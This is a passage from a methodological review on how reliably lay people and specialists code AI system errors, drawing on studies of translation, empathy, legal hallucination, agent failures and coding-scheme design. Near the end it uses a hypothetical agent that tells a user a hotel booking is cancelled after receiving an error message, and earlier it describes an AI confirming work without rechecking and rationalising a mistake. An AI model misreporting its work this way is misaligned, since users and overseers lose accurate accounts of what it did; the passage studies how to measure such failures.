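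The high value probably comes from the averaging. To save computing time, Dou and colleagues calculated α for each paragraph and took the mean. In most paragraphs nobody marked an encyclopedic error, so all ten workers gave every word the same label. If the calculation counted each of those paragraphs as perfect agreement, the mean would be near 1 even if the workers disagreed about every error they did mark. Dou and colleagues warn that α may be deceptively high for rare categories. A better measure of agreement is how often a second worker marked the same word, which ranged from 12% for encyclopedic errors to 61% for text that strayed from the opening sentence.

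The researchers also scored each worker against the other nine. Precision is the share of a worker's marked words that at least one of the nine had put in the same category. Recall is the share of the nine workers' marked words that the tenth worker also marked. Precision was above 0.5 in seven of the ten categories, and reached 0.88 for repetition and for straying from the opening sentence. Recall was never above 0.35, so a single trained worker missed most of what the others marked. This comparison lowers recall, because the nine workers' combined marks include every word that any one of them marked, including mistakes.

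The study did not compare the workers' labels with specialists', so it does not show how often the workers were right. The pattern in the combined labels was plausible, with larger models making fewer encyclopedic, common-sense and coherence errors and human writers making the fewest. But the error workers marked most often in the human-written articles was straying from the opening sentence, and Dou and colleagues suspect that many of those marks were false alarms.

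Scarecrow also tested older models: GPT-2, a similar model called Grover, and GPT-3. Many of their mistakes were obvious to anyone reading carefully. The paper's examples include nearly 100,000 astronauts living above the South Pole and a dress stitched at a spa. If a current chatbot gets a hotel's cancellation deadline wrong by a day, a careful reader can't tell from the text alone.

### Spotting a machine and spotting a mistake

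*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) found that readers recruited by conventional crowdsourcing could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Scarecrow was a response to that result, but crowd workers using it marked differences between GPT-3's paragraphs and human ones.

The results are compatible because the tasks differ. Readers don't need a theory of how machines write to say what is wrong with a paragraph, but they do need one to say who wrote it. The obvious theory, that machines write clumsily, no longer worked. Noticing a mistake doesn't identify the author either, because people make mistakes too and some machine-written paragraphs have none.

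Categories may also change how people read. Someone with "self-contradiction" on their list has a reason to check each sentence against earlier ones, which casual readers seldom do. Training adds worked examples, and an exam with a pass mark of 90 removes people who skim. Any of these might explain why the Scarecrow workers' labels were informative. The study had no untrained group doing the same task, so it can't show which of these mattered, or whether the exam mostly taught people or mostly selected them.

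### Translators and assessors under one protocol

A study of translation errors compares lay coders with specialists more directly. In *Beyond Prompts*, from the technology company Yandex, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (October 2026) had two groups mark errors in the same 600 English–Russian translations. Human translators and 13 machine systems, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, produced the translations. Most were good, with an average quality score of 9.3 out of 10, so the errors were subtler than GPT-2's.

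The specialists were 35 professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. The other group, called assessors, were 82 native Russian speakers who had shown advanced English on a standardised test. They did not need a translation degree or professional translation experience. Both groups received training in the protocol and took part in a calibration session. The assessors fit the definition of non-specialists, but they were not typical members of the public, since they worked in-house as evaluators and read English very well.

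Three translators annotated every translation. The researchers used two translators' annotations as reference labels and scored the third's against each, so the translators' scores show how well specialists match other specialists. They scored the assessors in the same way. A highlighted span counted as a match if it overlapped a reference span by even one character. The categories did not have to agree, so the scores measure only whether people found the errors.

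Assessors made some annotations while viewing two translations of the same text side by side, as the translators did, and others while viewing one translation at a time. The last row of the table covers annotations from the WMT translation competition, which used a simpler protocol.

| Annotators | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 | Recall of severe errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional translators | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 65.3 |
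| Assessors, side by side | 39.3 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Assessors, one at a time | 31.8 | 46.4 | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| Competition annotators | 12.3 | 61.9 | 20.6 | 26.6 |

Of every 100 errors that one translator marked, another translator found 47. An assessor found 39 when shown both translations and 32 when shown only one. An assessor's mark was slightly more likely than a translator's to match a reference error. Like the Scarecrow workers, assessors mostly fell short by missing errors rather than inventing them. The same gap appears for severe errors, which is more worrying because it means assessors did not miss only minor ones.

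The gap in F1 between translators and assessors was 2.7 points when both saw the translations side by side. The assessors' F1 fell by 5.1 points, nearly twice as much, when they saw one translation at a time. Researchers who tested assessors one translation at a time and translators side by side would have attributed the difference to a lack of training, when it came largely from the layout.

Even the 2.7 points may not be due to training in translation, because the two groups differed in other ways that would tend to help the translators. The translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment and the assessors took five. The competition annotators, who took about 68 seconds in the 2025 round, found far fewer errors than either group, as one would expect if recall depends on time spent looking. Only the translators had to pass the editing test. They also earned about twice the assessors'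 hourly rate according to the paper, or about three and a half times according to its cost estimates. Finally, translators supplied the reference labels, so any habit that translators share, such as objecting to a certain turn of phrase, counted in their favour.

Assessors may be good value for a project with a fixed budget. Popov and colleagues estimate that annotating 10,000 segments once, side by side, would cost $48,920 with translators and $6,500 with assessors. A system that merged the reports of three language models was cheaper still, at about $1,720, and was better than both human groups at finding errors. It found 60.3% of the reference errors with a precision of 45.8%. Translators were still better at choosing which of two translations was better overall (75.3%, against 69.3% for the system and 68.0% for side-by-side assessors).

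### When crowd workers ranked systems differently

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in the output of the top systems from the 2020 WMT competition. The translators ranked the systems substantially differently than crowd workers had, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers.

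Besides having more training than the crowd, the professionals could see the whole document and followed an explicit error-analysis procedure that Freitag and colleagues were proposing as an improvement on existing practice. The Yandex assessors were non-specialists like the crowd, but they had a detailed error protocol and a calibration session. Taken together, the two studies make the procedure at least as plausible an explanation for the difference in results as who the raters were, although neither study varied the two separately.

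The quality of the systems also matters. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies that had justified using crowd workers relied on older translation systems, so their findings might not apply to better ones. The same doubt applies to Scarecrow, because newer systems make fewer blatant errors and people who can catch those may miss subtle ones.

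This would distort both error totals and comparisons between models. Suppose an old chatbot makes 100 errors in a test and lay coders catch 60 of them. Its successor makes 80 errors, but they are harder to see and the same coders catch 24. The coders' count would fall by 60%, although the actual number of errors fell by only 20%. This could happen even if the coders had perfect precision and agreed with one another in both rounds.

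### Judging empathy

The largest gap between lay coders and specialists was in judging empathic communication, which many people would consider an ordinary human skill. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared crowd workers, language models and three experts as judges of 200 text conversations in which one party described a personal problem and a person tried to offer support. Because people wrote the replies being judged, the study provides no direct evidence about AI failures. It is still useful because all the groups answered the same questions about the same conversations.

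The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own questions, 21 in all. The questions included how far the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions and how far they gave unsolicited advice. Judges answered on three-, five- or seven-point scales. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted κ, which treats large disagreements as worse than small ones.

Median agreement (κ) was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average rating. The paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 0.20, but its question-by-question values support 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model used for the main comparison, reached 0.60 with the experts.

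The crowd also gave more generous ratings than the experts, with higher averages on 18 of the 21 questions. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowd worker agreed, but others recorded it as validating the person's emotions, showing understanding or encouraging them to say more. In 48% of the conversations in that dataset that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way.

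Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay judges gave credit for good intentions, while the experts judged the words. If so, lay coders of chatbot conversations might also be lenient with a reply that sounds kind but fails to answer the question. The crowd workers in this study read the sentences but put them in the wrong category, whereas the Yandex assessors overlooked errors.

The experts and the crowd had very different preparation. Two of the experts were senior communication professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them and spent more than a year reviewing such frameworks. All three were also among the paper's authors, so shared ideas may have raised their agreement. For this study they received only a brief overview and the questions the crowd answered. The crowd workers' preparation varied by dataset, so comparing datasets gives a rough check on whether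 training helped. Each κ value in this table is the median across a dataset's questions, calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Dataset | Crowd workers' preparation | Crowd ratings per conversation | κ between experts | κ between crowd and experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathetic Dialogues | None reported | 2 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| EPITOME | Up to an hour, with feedback on 100 annotations | 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
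| Perceived Empathy | None reported | 2–4 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Lend an Ear | Examples for each question | 2–11 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training nor averaging closes the gap with experts. They point to a simple question in EPITOME, whether the reply tried to explore the other person's experiences. On that question, the trained workers' agreement with the experts was 0.51, while the experts' agreement with each other was about 0.76. But on EPITOME's other two questions, the trained workers matched the experts' median rating better than pairs of experts typically matched each other. Over the whole dataset, the trained workers came closest to the experts, even though only one worker rated each conversation.

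This is weak evidence for training, because the datasets also differed in their conversations, questions and scales. The crowd also had an advantage over the pairs of experts, because it was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. Still, the overall figure of 0.33 combines workers who had an hour of practice with workers who may have had none, so it is not a good measure of what trained lay coders can do.

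The language model's 0.60 also needs care, because its instructions included a framework based on the researchers' reading of the literature and three expert-scored example conversations from each dataset. No crowd worker is reported to have been given examples scored by these experts. The comparison therefore does not show how crowd workers would have done with the same help, though the model may well be the better judge. The model tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67 across questions). This relationship was weak for the crowd (0.17).

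It is also unclear whose judgement should count. In one dataset, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median κ of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. Even so, experts' labels are a questionable standard for studying whether users felt understood.

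### Defects in pictures

People can spot some defects in images, such as the wrong number of fingers, without technical training. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, asked 29 participants to find defects in 600 AI-generated images of people, hands, objects and scenes. The participants first practised on 11 images and saw the defects that two researchers had marked in them, but they did not have to agree with the researchers.

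For each image, participants could report a defect of the whole picture, such as an unnatural style, or click on a faulty spot and choose a reason, such as a wrong number of fingers. They could also do both, or type a description if no reason fitted. The participants each spent about ten hours on the task over two weeks and made 18,906 annotations in total. Most participants found no defect in 136 of the images of objects and scenes, but in only 18 of the images of people and hands, although there were about as many images of each kind.

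The study shows that people will do this work at length and produce data with a sensible pattern. It provides much less evidence about how consistently they did it. The main text gives no agreement coefficient, no comparison with specialists' labels and no account of the participants' training or occupations. Hu and colleagues also removed six of the 29 participants before the analysis, based on how long each person took, how consistently they labelled 12 repeated images, and how far they agreed with the majority.

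Checking whether people code repeated images consistently is a sound way to find careless coders. Removing people for disagreeing with the majority is riskier. It raises agreement among those who remain, but in tasks where lay coders usually err by missing things, it may also remove some of the best ones. For example, a participant who noticed that a shadow fell the wrong way would be in the minority if most of the others had missed it.

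### Lawyers coding an AI's legal errors

Specialists in law coded the errors of AI legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). They put just over 200 legal questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and to GPT-4, then judged the answers by hand, using what they describe as their expert knowledge of law. The paper does not say whether the coders also had training in AI, so it does not prove that lawyers with no technical background can do this coding.

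Under this scheme, a coder first decides whether the answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal. If it is correct, the coder then checks whether the cited sources support it. An answer counts as a hallucination if it states something false or cites a source that does not support it. Refusals and correct answers that lack citations for their main claims count as incomplete.

To test the written instructions, the researchers gave 48 responses to a fourth coder, who knew the procedure only from the written criteria and had not discussed the task with the three original coders or seen their labels. The fourth coder's final labels (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) matched the originals on 41 of the 48 responses (85.4%), with a κ of 0.77. This is close to what Krippendorff asks for, a scheme that works for someone who did not help write it. The sample was small, and by a rough calculation the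 true κ could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9.

The 0.77 is at the upper end of the engineers' range for isolated failures. The coders did not need to know how the tools worked, because they judged only the answer and its sources, which a lawyer can read. They did not have to decide whether the search had fetched the wrong case or the language model had misread the right one.

Lay coders could learn the same definitions in an afternoon, but they would struggle to apply them. One answer from Westlaw's tool described a later Nebraska Supreme Court case as reversing a decision of the United States Supreme Court, which a state court has no power to do on a question of federal law. A lawyer would see the error at once, but a lay coder would have to know to check whether the Nebraska court had that power. Other answers cited a real case but reported the opposite of what the court had decided.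 To find that error, a coder has to read the judgment and distinguish the court's ruling from the arguments it rejected.

These mistakes are hard to detect, but once someone has pointed out that the cited case contradicts the answer, anyone who has read the scheme can label it a hallucination. A lay group's score on this material would therefore depend heavily on whether the coders received the answer alone, the answer with its sources, or the answer with a lawyer's summary of the sources. Nobody has yet published a comparison of these three conditions.

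### Who labels the failures of agents and chatbots

Recent taxonomies of AI failures have drawn on experts, users' complaints and language models, but apparently not on lay people whose performance was measured. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two expert annotators labelled 330 cases in which several AI agents had discussed a medical problem, with an average κ of 0.76. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labelled 50 records of AI systems doing research and revised the categories until they reached consensus.

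Ordinary users play a larger part in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts Reddit complaints about agents' conduct into 23 categories. The users noticed that something had gone wrong and described it in their own words. Annotators then applied the categories, with an average κ of 0.71. The posts suggest that people who use agents can detect and describe many failures, but the κ measures only the annotators' agreement, and many of the Reddit users may be programmers.

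*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instead of human coders to tag conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers supervised the tagging. They used models because, they say, thoroughly reviewing a single transcript can take extensive research, and people can often do it only with an AI's help.

If that is right, the related tests were easier than the real task in one important way, because their items were short. A Scarecrow paragraph had at most 145 tokens, or roughly 110 words. The Yandex segments averaged 377 characters, and even the longest set of empathy conversations had a median of 385 words. Coders could see each whole item at once and, in the translation study, had the original beside it. Lay coders found 39 of every 100 errors in a few sentences of Russian, but both they and the professionals might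 find far fewer in an agent's long log.

Beesetty's is still the closest test on recent AI output. It used native speakers and covered a single kind of reasoning failure. Repeating it with several categories of failure and with people whose technical backgrounds are known would be a modest project.

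## Which failure categories non-specialists can apply, and how to write them

Anyone repeating Beesetty's test with several failure categories would have to choose which to include, and that choice could matter more than who the coders are. Scarecrow's workers had all passed the same exam, but their annotations overlapped far more in some categories than in others. If some categories are reliable no matter who applies them, researchers could give those to lay coders and keep the rest for specialists.

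### What a coder has to know

Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her son weighs 12 kilograms. Later she asks how much fever syrup to give him, and the chatbot answers 10 ml, citing the leaflet in the box. The leaflet gives 5 ml for a child of that weight. Further down, the chatbot recommends 5 ml without mentioning the change. A coder could look for several failures in this conversation:

| Category | Question for the coder | What the coder needs |
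| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Does the chatbot give two different doses? | The conversation |
| False citation | Does the leaflet give the dose that the chatbot attributed to it? | The conversation and the leaflet |
| Wrong dose | Is 10 ml too much for this child? | Knowledge of medicines |
| Lost context | Did the chatbot lose track of the child's weight? | Knowledge of what happened inside the chatbot |

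The table runs from easiest to hardest for a lay coder. Repetition belongs with contradiction because both are visible in the text. Deception belongs with lost context because the coder has to infer an aim or a cause that the conversation doesn't show. A pharmacist would be better than most parents at recognising a wrong dose, but no better at telling whether the chatbot lost track of the child's weight or used it and miscalculated.

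The difficulty also depends on what the coder receives, as with the answers from the legal research tools. Someone who has the leaflet can recognise the wrong dose without medical training, and a contradiction that is obvious in a short chat may be easy to miss in a long log.

### The same coders on different categories

Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, asked six language models matching questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Two fluent Hausa speakers with no clinical qualification scored all 128 answers without seeing each other's scores.

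The two coders' agreement (κ) was 0.98 on which language the answer was in, 0.89 on how well written it was, 0.70 on whether it was medically correct, and 0.22 on whether it was harmful. Both coders scored the same answers in every category, so differences in their training cannot explain why agreement varied.

The 0.70 is encouraging, because judging medical advice normally takes medical knowledge. For each question, the researchers gave the raters the point that a correct answer had to include and the statements it must not include, based on Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. An answer that recommended chloroquine for malaria, or told a tuberculosis patient to stop treatment after two months, broke an explicit rule, so the raters did not need to know why it was dangerous. However, no clinician checked the scores, and Oladimeji and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician might have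 weighed partly correct answers differently.

On harm, the raters agreed on 82.8% of answers. The reported figures imply that the first rater flagged about 26 answers as harmful and the second only about four. Oladimeji and colleagues attribute the low κ to how rare the "harmful" label was, but they found a more specific cause when they inspected the 22 disagreements. Nearly all involved an emergency, such as a child with malaria who could not drink, and a model that had replied in garbled or evasive Hausa. One rater considered these replies harmful because a family that needed urgent advice would not get it, while the other did not because garbled text contains no dangerous advice. Two doctors working from the same instructions could have split in the same way, since the list of forbidden statements covered bad advice but not missing advice.

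In *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the same coders also agreed far more on one question than on another. Three workers recruited through the online platform Prolific read 200 procedures written by language models, for tasks such as cooking a dish or selling a share in an apartment. They looked for any failure serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. Their α was 0.593 for whether a procedure contained such a failure, but 0.307 for where the first one occurred. One possible reason is that many failures are omissions, and a missing step has no obvious location. Location was the easier question for the engineers in *Repair or Resample?*, who agreed more on the kind of step where a run went wrong than on what to call the failure.

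These comparisons show that the category matters, but not that it matters more than the coder. Testing that would require several groups of coders to apply several categories. Kumar and colleagues' study of empathic conversations comes close to such a test, and its results count against the idea that the category matters more. If the same questions were easy or hard for everyone, the crowd should have come closest to the experts on the questions where the experts agreed most with each other, but that tendency was weak.

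### Ten categories, coded twice

If reliability depended only on the category, a category that was easy to apply in one sample should also be easy in another. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* provides a test of this, because medical experts applied its ten categories in two exercises. In one, two experts read whole logs of AI agents discussing a case and ticked every failure they found. In the other, three experts looked at one step of a log at a time and decided whether a particular failure had occurred there.

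| Failure | κ, two experts, 330 whole logs | κ, three experts, 40 single steps per category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent misreads facts in the case | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| An agent ignores the image or evades the question | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| An agent's assigned specialty does not fit the case | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| An agent's reply lacks the expertise of its role | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Agents repeat their first views | 0.73 | 0.73 |
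| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| The decision favours a speaker's role over the evidence | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| The decision ignores contradictions between the reasons for it | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| An agent reverses its view without new information | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The two columns barely correlate (about 0.2). For example, agreement on "overriding a correct minority" ties for the highest in whole logs but is among the lowest in single steps. Chance explains some of this, since each category had only 40 cases. The second exercise probably also contained more borderline cases. A language model had flagged half of its 400 steps as failures, and a majority of the experts rejected 48 of those 200 flags.

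The single-step figures fit the proposed order of difficulty fairly well. The lowest values are for failures in how the agents reached a decision. To record that a decision favoured a speaker's role, for instance, a coder has to conclude that a view won because of who held it. A category can also be harder to apply than its name suggests. To record that the decision-maker ignored a contradiction, a coder has to know that two proposed locations for a disease rule each other out, then judge whether the decision-maker overlooked the conflict.

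The medical experts agreed well on whether a reply lacked the expertise of its role, with κ values of 0.88 and 0.71. Lay coders could hardly do the same, because they would have to know what a radiologist would notice in a scan that a general physician would miss. Together, these results suggest that reliability depends on whether coders have the knowledge a category requires, either from their training or from the material in front of them.

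### Agreeing on causes

One of the highest agreement figures for classifying AI failures comes from categories that name causes, which should be among the hardest to apply. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. They took the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong and sorted the errors into seven root causes.

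In "last-frame anchoring", for example, the judges rely too heavily on the final screenshot. An agent creates the folder that the user asked for and then moves to another screen, and the judges report failure because the folder is no longer in view. In "constraint violation", the judges overlook a condition of the task, for instance by accepting any car park when the user asked for the nearest one.

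Two raters independently classified 30 of these errors and agreed on 29, giving a κ of 0.957. Wang and colleagues credit the definitions, which describe concrete, observable behaviour. The definitions probably helped, but the raters also had far more information than a coder usually gets. They saw the task, the agent's steps, the true outcome and the judges' written reasoning. Four of the causes apply only when judges wrongly report failure, and the other three only when they wrongly report success, so knowing the true outcome ruled out about half the options. The raters could often read in a judge's explanation that it had relied on the last screenshot. But a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict, so the raters could have agreed on the wrong cause.

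The test was also so small that two more disagreements would have lowered κ to about 0.87. Wang and colleagues do not describe the raters' backgrounds, so the result cannot be attributed to lay people.

Agreement was lower on the apparently simpler question of whether the agent had succeeded. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs as success or failure, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.77. They were not given the true outcome, because their labels were used to establish it.

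### Six patterns inside "hallucination"

Most users who encounter a failure have only the conversation as evidence. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) offers these users a vocabulary for describing failures. Beyer was one such user, with no experience of working with AI before using the chatbot Claude for legal research on several related lawsuits. Over more than 660 hours, Beyer noticed the same kinds of mistakes recurring and began to name them, often after asking Claude what type of mistake it had just made.

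The resulting list of 22 patterns, written with Claude, groups mistakes by the logic behind them instead of by how they look. Each pattern has a cause type, such as "training artifact" or "architectural", meant to help a user's report reach the right engineers.

Beyer's main example of a category that is too broad is "hallucination". Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures uses that term, and the United States standards institute NIST uses "confabulation". According to Beyer, both merge six different patterns:

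- **Citation drift:** details become less accurate as an answer gets longer.
- **Confidence calibration:** the AI sounds equally sure when it is right and when it is guessing.
- **Completeness illusion:** the AI presents a partial analysis as a full one.
- **Interpolation error:** the AI fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention.
- **Retrieval contamination:** the AI brings in associations from its training data that do not apply.
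- **Verification-induced fabrication:** asked to check its work, the AI confirms it without rechecking.

The argument for separating them is practical. A user who encounters an interpolation error should give the AI more source material, but Beyer argues that this would make retrieval contamination worse. If that is right, neither the user nor the developer can tell from a report of "hallucination" what to do next.

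However, a coder would struggle to tell those two patterns apart, because both can produce the same answer. Suppose a chatbot says that a litigant has 30 days to appeal, but the limit in that state is 20 days and a neighbouring state allows 30. The chatbot may have invented a plausible number, which would be an interpolation error, or used the neighbouring state's rule, which would be retrieval contamination. The same answer could also come from the rule that was most common in its training data, a separate pattern that Beyer calls "jurisdiction default".

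A lay coder could look up the limits in both states and find that the wrong answer matches the neighbour's. This is a clue, but 30 days is also a likely number for a model to make up. An engineer with only the transcript couldn't determine more. Someone with access to the model could ask it about many other states and check whether its wrong answers kept matching neighbouring rules, but a coder can't run that experiment from a transcript.

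Beyer's concept of "retrospective coherence bias" gives another reason to doubt the causes. It is the tendency of an AI, when asked about a mistake, to work backwards from the outcome to a convincing justification. For example, Claude once saved updates to the wrong project folder, then explained why that folder was appropriate. If such explanations are unreliable, Claude's answers about what type of mistake it had made are weak evidence too. The scheme also needs correcting before anyone else can use it. Beyer counts retrospective coherence bias among the 22 patterns, but the abridged paper's table of 22 has no entry for it, so a coder working from the table could not record it.

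Other patterns are more promising for lay coders. "Cross-reference failure" means that the AI contradicts itself. "Capability amnesia" means that it loses awareness of a tool it has already used. A coder can recognise this when a chatbot searches the web and later claims that it cannot. "Prior decay" means that earlier instructions have less effect as a conversation gets longer. A coder can find the instruction and the later reply that broke it, but does not need to decide whether the length of the conversation caused the lapse.

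Like the Reddit complaints about agents, Beyer's list suggests that users can notice and describe failures, but not that a second person would give them the same labels. The abridged paper does not report whether independent coders agreed. Beyer stresses that the list came from one researcher on one project and asks practitioners in other fields to test it.

### From a first draft to a fixed codebook

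A scheme usually begins with someone reading a batch of failures and writing down what they have in common. Chang and colleagues read procedures that models had written, then defined a "critical failure" as an omission, an unneeded action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or another departure from a reference procedure that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. Coders could compare each procedure with the reference. In the apartment example, it was a critical failure to leave out the reference's 30-day wait for the co-owners to say whether they wanted to buy the share. In an example about making a terracotta pot as a gift, a gift message that differed from the reference did not count as a critical failure.

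The next step is a pilot with people who did not write the scheme. Chang and colleagues collected 300 annotations in early pilots, and agreement was only α = 0.273. Many annotators flagged any difference from the reference, while others missed indisputable failures because the text read smoothly. Telling annotators in general to be stricter would have reduced the missed failures but increased the false alarms. They needed a clearer boundary between a failure and a harmless variation.

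An overall coefficient does not show which boundary is causing trouble. For that, researchers can count how often each pair of categories gets mixed up. In this imaginary pilot, two coders sort 100 failures using three of Beyer's patterns:

| | B: interpolation | B: contamination | B: self-contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: interpolation | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| A: contamination | 15 | 18 | 1 |
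| A: self-contradiction | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Overall agreement is mediocre (κ = 0.49), but it varies by category. The coders almost always agree on self-contradiction, but they have trouble telling interpolation from contamination. Of the 68 failures that both coders put in one of those two categories, they chose the same one for only 38, little better than tossing a coin.

Merging the two categories that the coders confused would raise κ to 0.90 without making either coder better at judging failures. It would also recreate the broad category that Beyer objects to. Merging makes sense if nobody would act differently on the two labels. Otherwise, the researchers have to find observable evidence that separates the categories, or leave the distinction to people who can run experiments on the model.

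Sometimes the remedy is to split a category. The harm label in the Hausa study combined dangerous advice with a failure to give urgent advice, and two labels would have let both raters record what they saw. Oladimeji and colleagues kept one label and added a decision rule. An answer that failed to tell someone in an emergency to seek urgent care would count as harmful even if it was unintelligible, but unintelligible answers to other questions would not. Under this rule, the share of the smaller models' Hausa answers counted as harmful fell from 38% to 25%. They wrote the rule after seeing the disagreements and used it to settle them, so they rightly keep 0.22 as the measure of reliability. Testing the rule would require raters to code new answers independently.

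Decision rules also need examples, especially of cases that nearly qualify. The final training in *How2Everything* showed annotators five critical failures and six acceptable variations. Without the variations, annotators who tended to flag every difference would probably have kept doing so.

Once annotators rarely confuse the categories, the researchers freeze the codebook and measure agreement on new material, because changing a definition halfway through would give early and late labels different meanings. The final α in *How2Everything* was 0.593, more than double the pilot's. The clearer instructions probably contributed, but Chang and colleagues had also given candidates a short qualification test, kept the three who best understood the task, and removed procedures that required specialised knowledge. The figure therefore applies to selected workers on suitable material, but it is still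 about as high as the 0.62 that trained engineers reached when choosing the main category of an agent's failure.

### Replacing "deception" with three questions

A category that requires an inference about a system's aims can sometimes become a set of questions about what happened. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to cancel a hotel booking. The agent tries to do so on the hotel's website, receives an error message and tells the user, "Your booking is cancelled." To call this deception, a coder would have to know that the agent was trying to mislead the user. It may simply have misread the error message. Researchers could replace that judgement with three yes/no questions:

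1. Did the agent tell the user that it had completed a specific action?
2. Does the log contain confirmation that the action was completed?
3. Before the agent told the user this, had it received a message that the action had failed?

If the answers are yes, no and yes, the coder records a "false report of success after a failure message". Lay coders could answer these questions if the researchers displayed the log in plain words. They would still need rules for borderline cases, such as that a page loading normally does not confirm a cancellation, or that "I sent the request" reports only that the agent sent something.

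The questions give these results for four possible runs:

| What happened | What the agent told the user | Answers | Recorded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The website returned an error | "Your booking is cancelled." | Yes, no, yes | Yes |
| The website confirmed the cancellation | "Your booking is cancelled." | Yes, yes, no | No |
| The agent never opened the website | "Your booking is cancelled." | Yes, no, no | No |
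| The website returned an error | "You don't need to worry about the booking any more." | No, no, yes | No |

### When reliability comes at the expense of meaning

Coders would probably agree on nearly all of these answers, but the new category no longer measures deception. It includes an agent that honestly misread an error message, and it leaves out the agent that never tried to cancel and the one that used vague reassurance. A user might consider either of those more deceptive than the run that was recorded. A fourth question could identify the agent that never tried. Vague reassurance is harder to capture because whether it misleads depends on how the user understands it.

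The gap could distort comparisons over time. If a developer trained its agent to avoid flatly false statements, the agent might switch to vague reassurances. The count of false reports would fall even if the agent misled users as often as before.

The other ways of improving agreement carry similar risks. Merging Beyer's six patterns would hide differences that might call for different repairs. In the Hausa study, counting only dangerous statements as harm would have been a simpler rule for the raters, but it would have excluded a garbled reply to the parents of a child who could not drink. In *How2Everything*, asking only whether a procedure contains a failure gives more consistent labels than asking where the first one is, but a developer needs to know where the failure is to repair the procedure.

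Researchers can check the simple category against the judgement it replaced. Specialists could examine a sample of agent runs, including some that the lay coders did not record. They could use the logs and further tests of the model to decide which runs involved deception, though even they might not always be able to tell. If their decisions often differed from the lay labels, the researchers could still publish the count of false reports, which would help people decide whether to trust an agent with a booking, but they should not present it as a measure of deception.

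## Combining many coders, and what their disagreement means

Lay coders can be useful even when they miss most of the errors in a text, as Scarecrow's workers and the Yandex assessors did, because researchers can have several people code the same text and combine their results. Whether the combined result is better than one person's depends on how researchers combine the results and on whether the coders make the same mistakes.

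### When a majority is better than its members

Suppose five coders each decide whether a chatbot's answer contradicts the document it cites. Each coder is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one coder's mistake on an answer tells you nothing about whether the next coder will get it wrong too. The majority is right if at least three of the five are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 (there are 10 ways to choose the three)
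- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

These add up to 0.837, so five coders who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such coders, the majority is right 98% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result about juries in 1785. The effect reverses when coders are wrong more often than right. If each coder is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15%.

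An accuracy of 40% may seem unlikely, since tossing a coin would give 50%. But coders can easily do worse than a coin on answers that look right and aren't. Suppose that 60 answers out of 100 are easy, and each coder judges them correctly 90% of the time, while the other 40 are misleading, and each coder is right about those only 40% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but voting has a very different effect:

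| Coders voting | Accuracy if all answers are equally hard | Accuracy if 60 are easy and 40 misleading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 72% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 66% |

In the last column, going from five coders to 25 makes the result worse, because the majority becomes more likely to mislabel the misleading answers. Researchers who knew only that their coders averaged 70% accuracy couldn't tell which column described them. They would need reference labels for a sample of answers and would have to check accuracy separately on the kinds of answer most likely to mislead.

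### Why coders make the same mistakes

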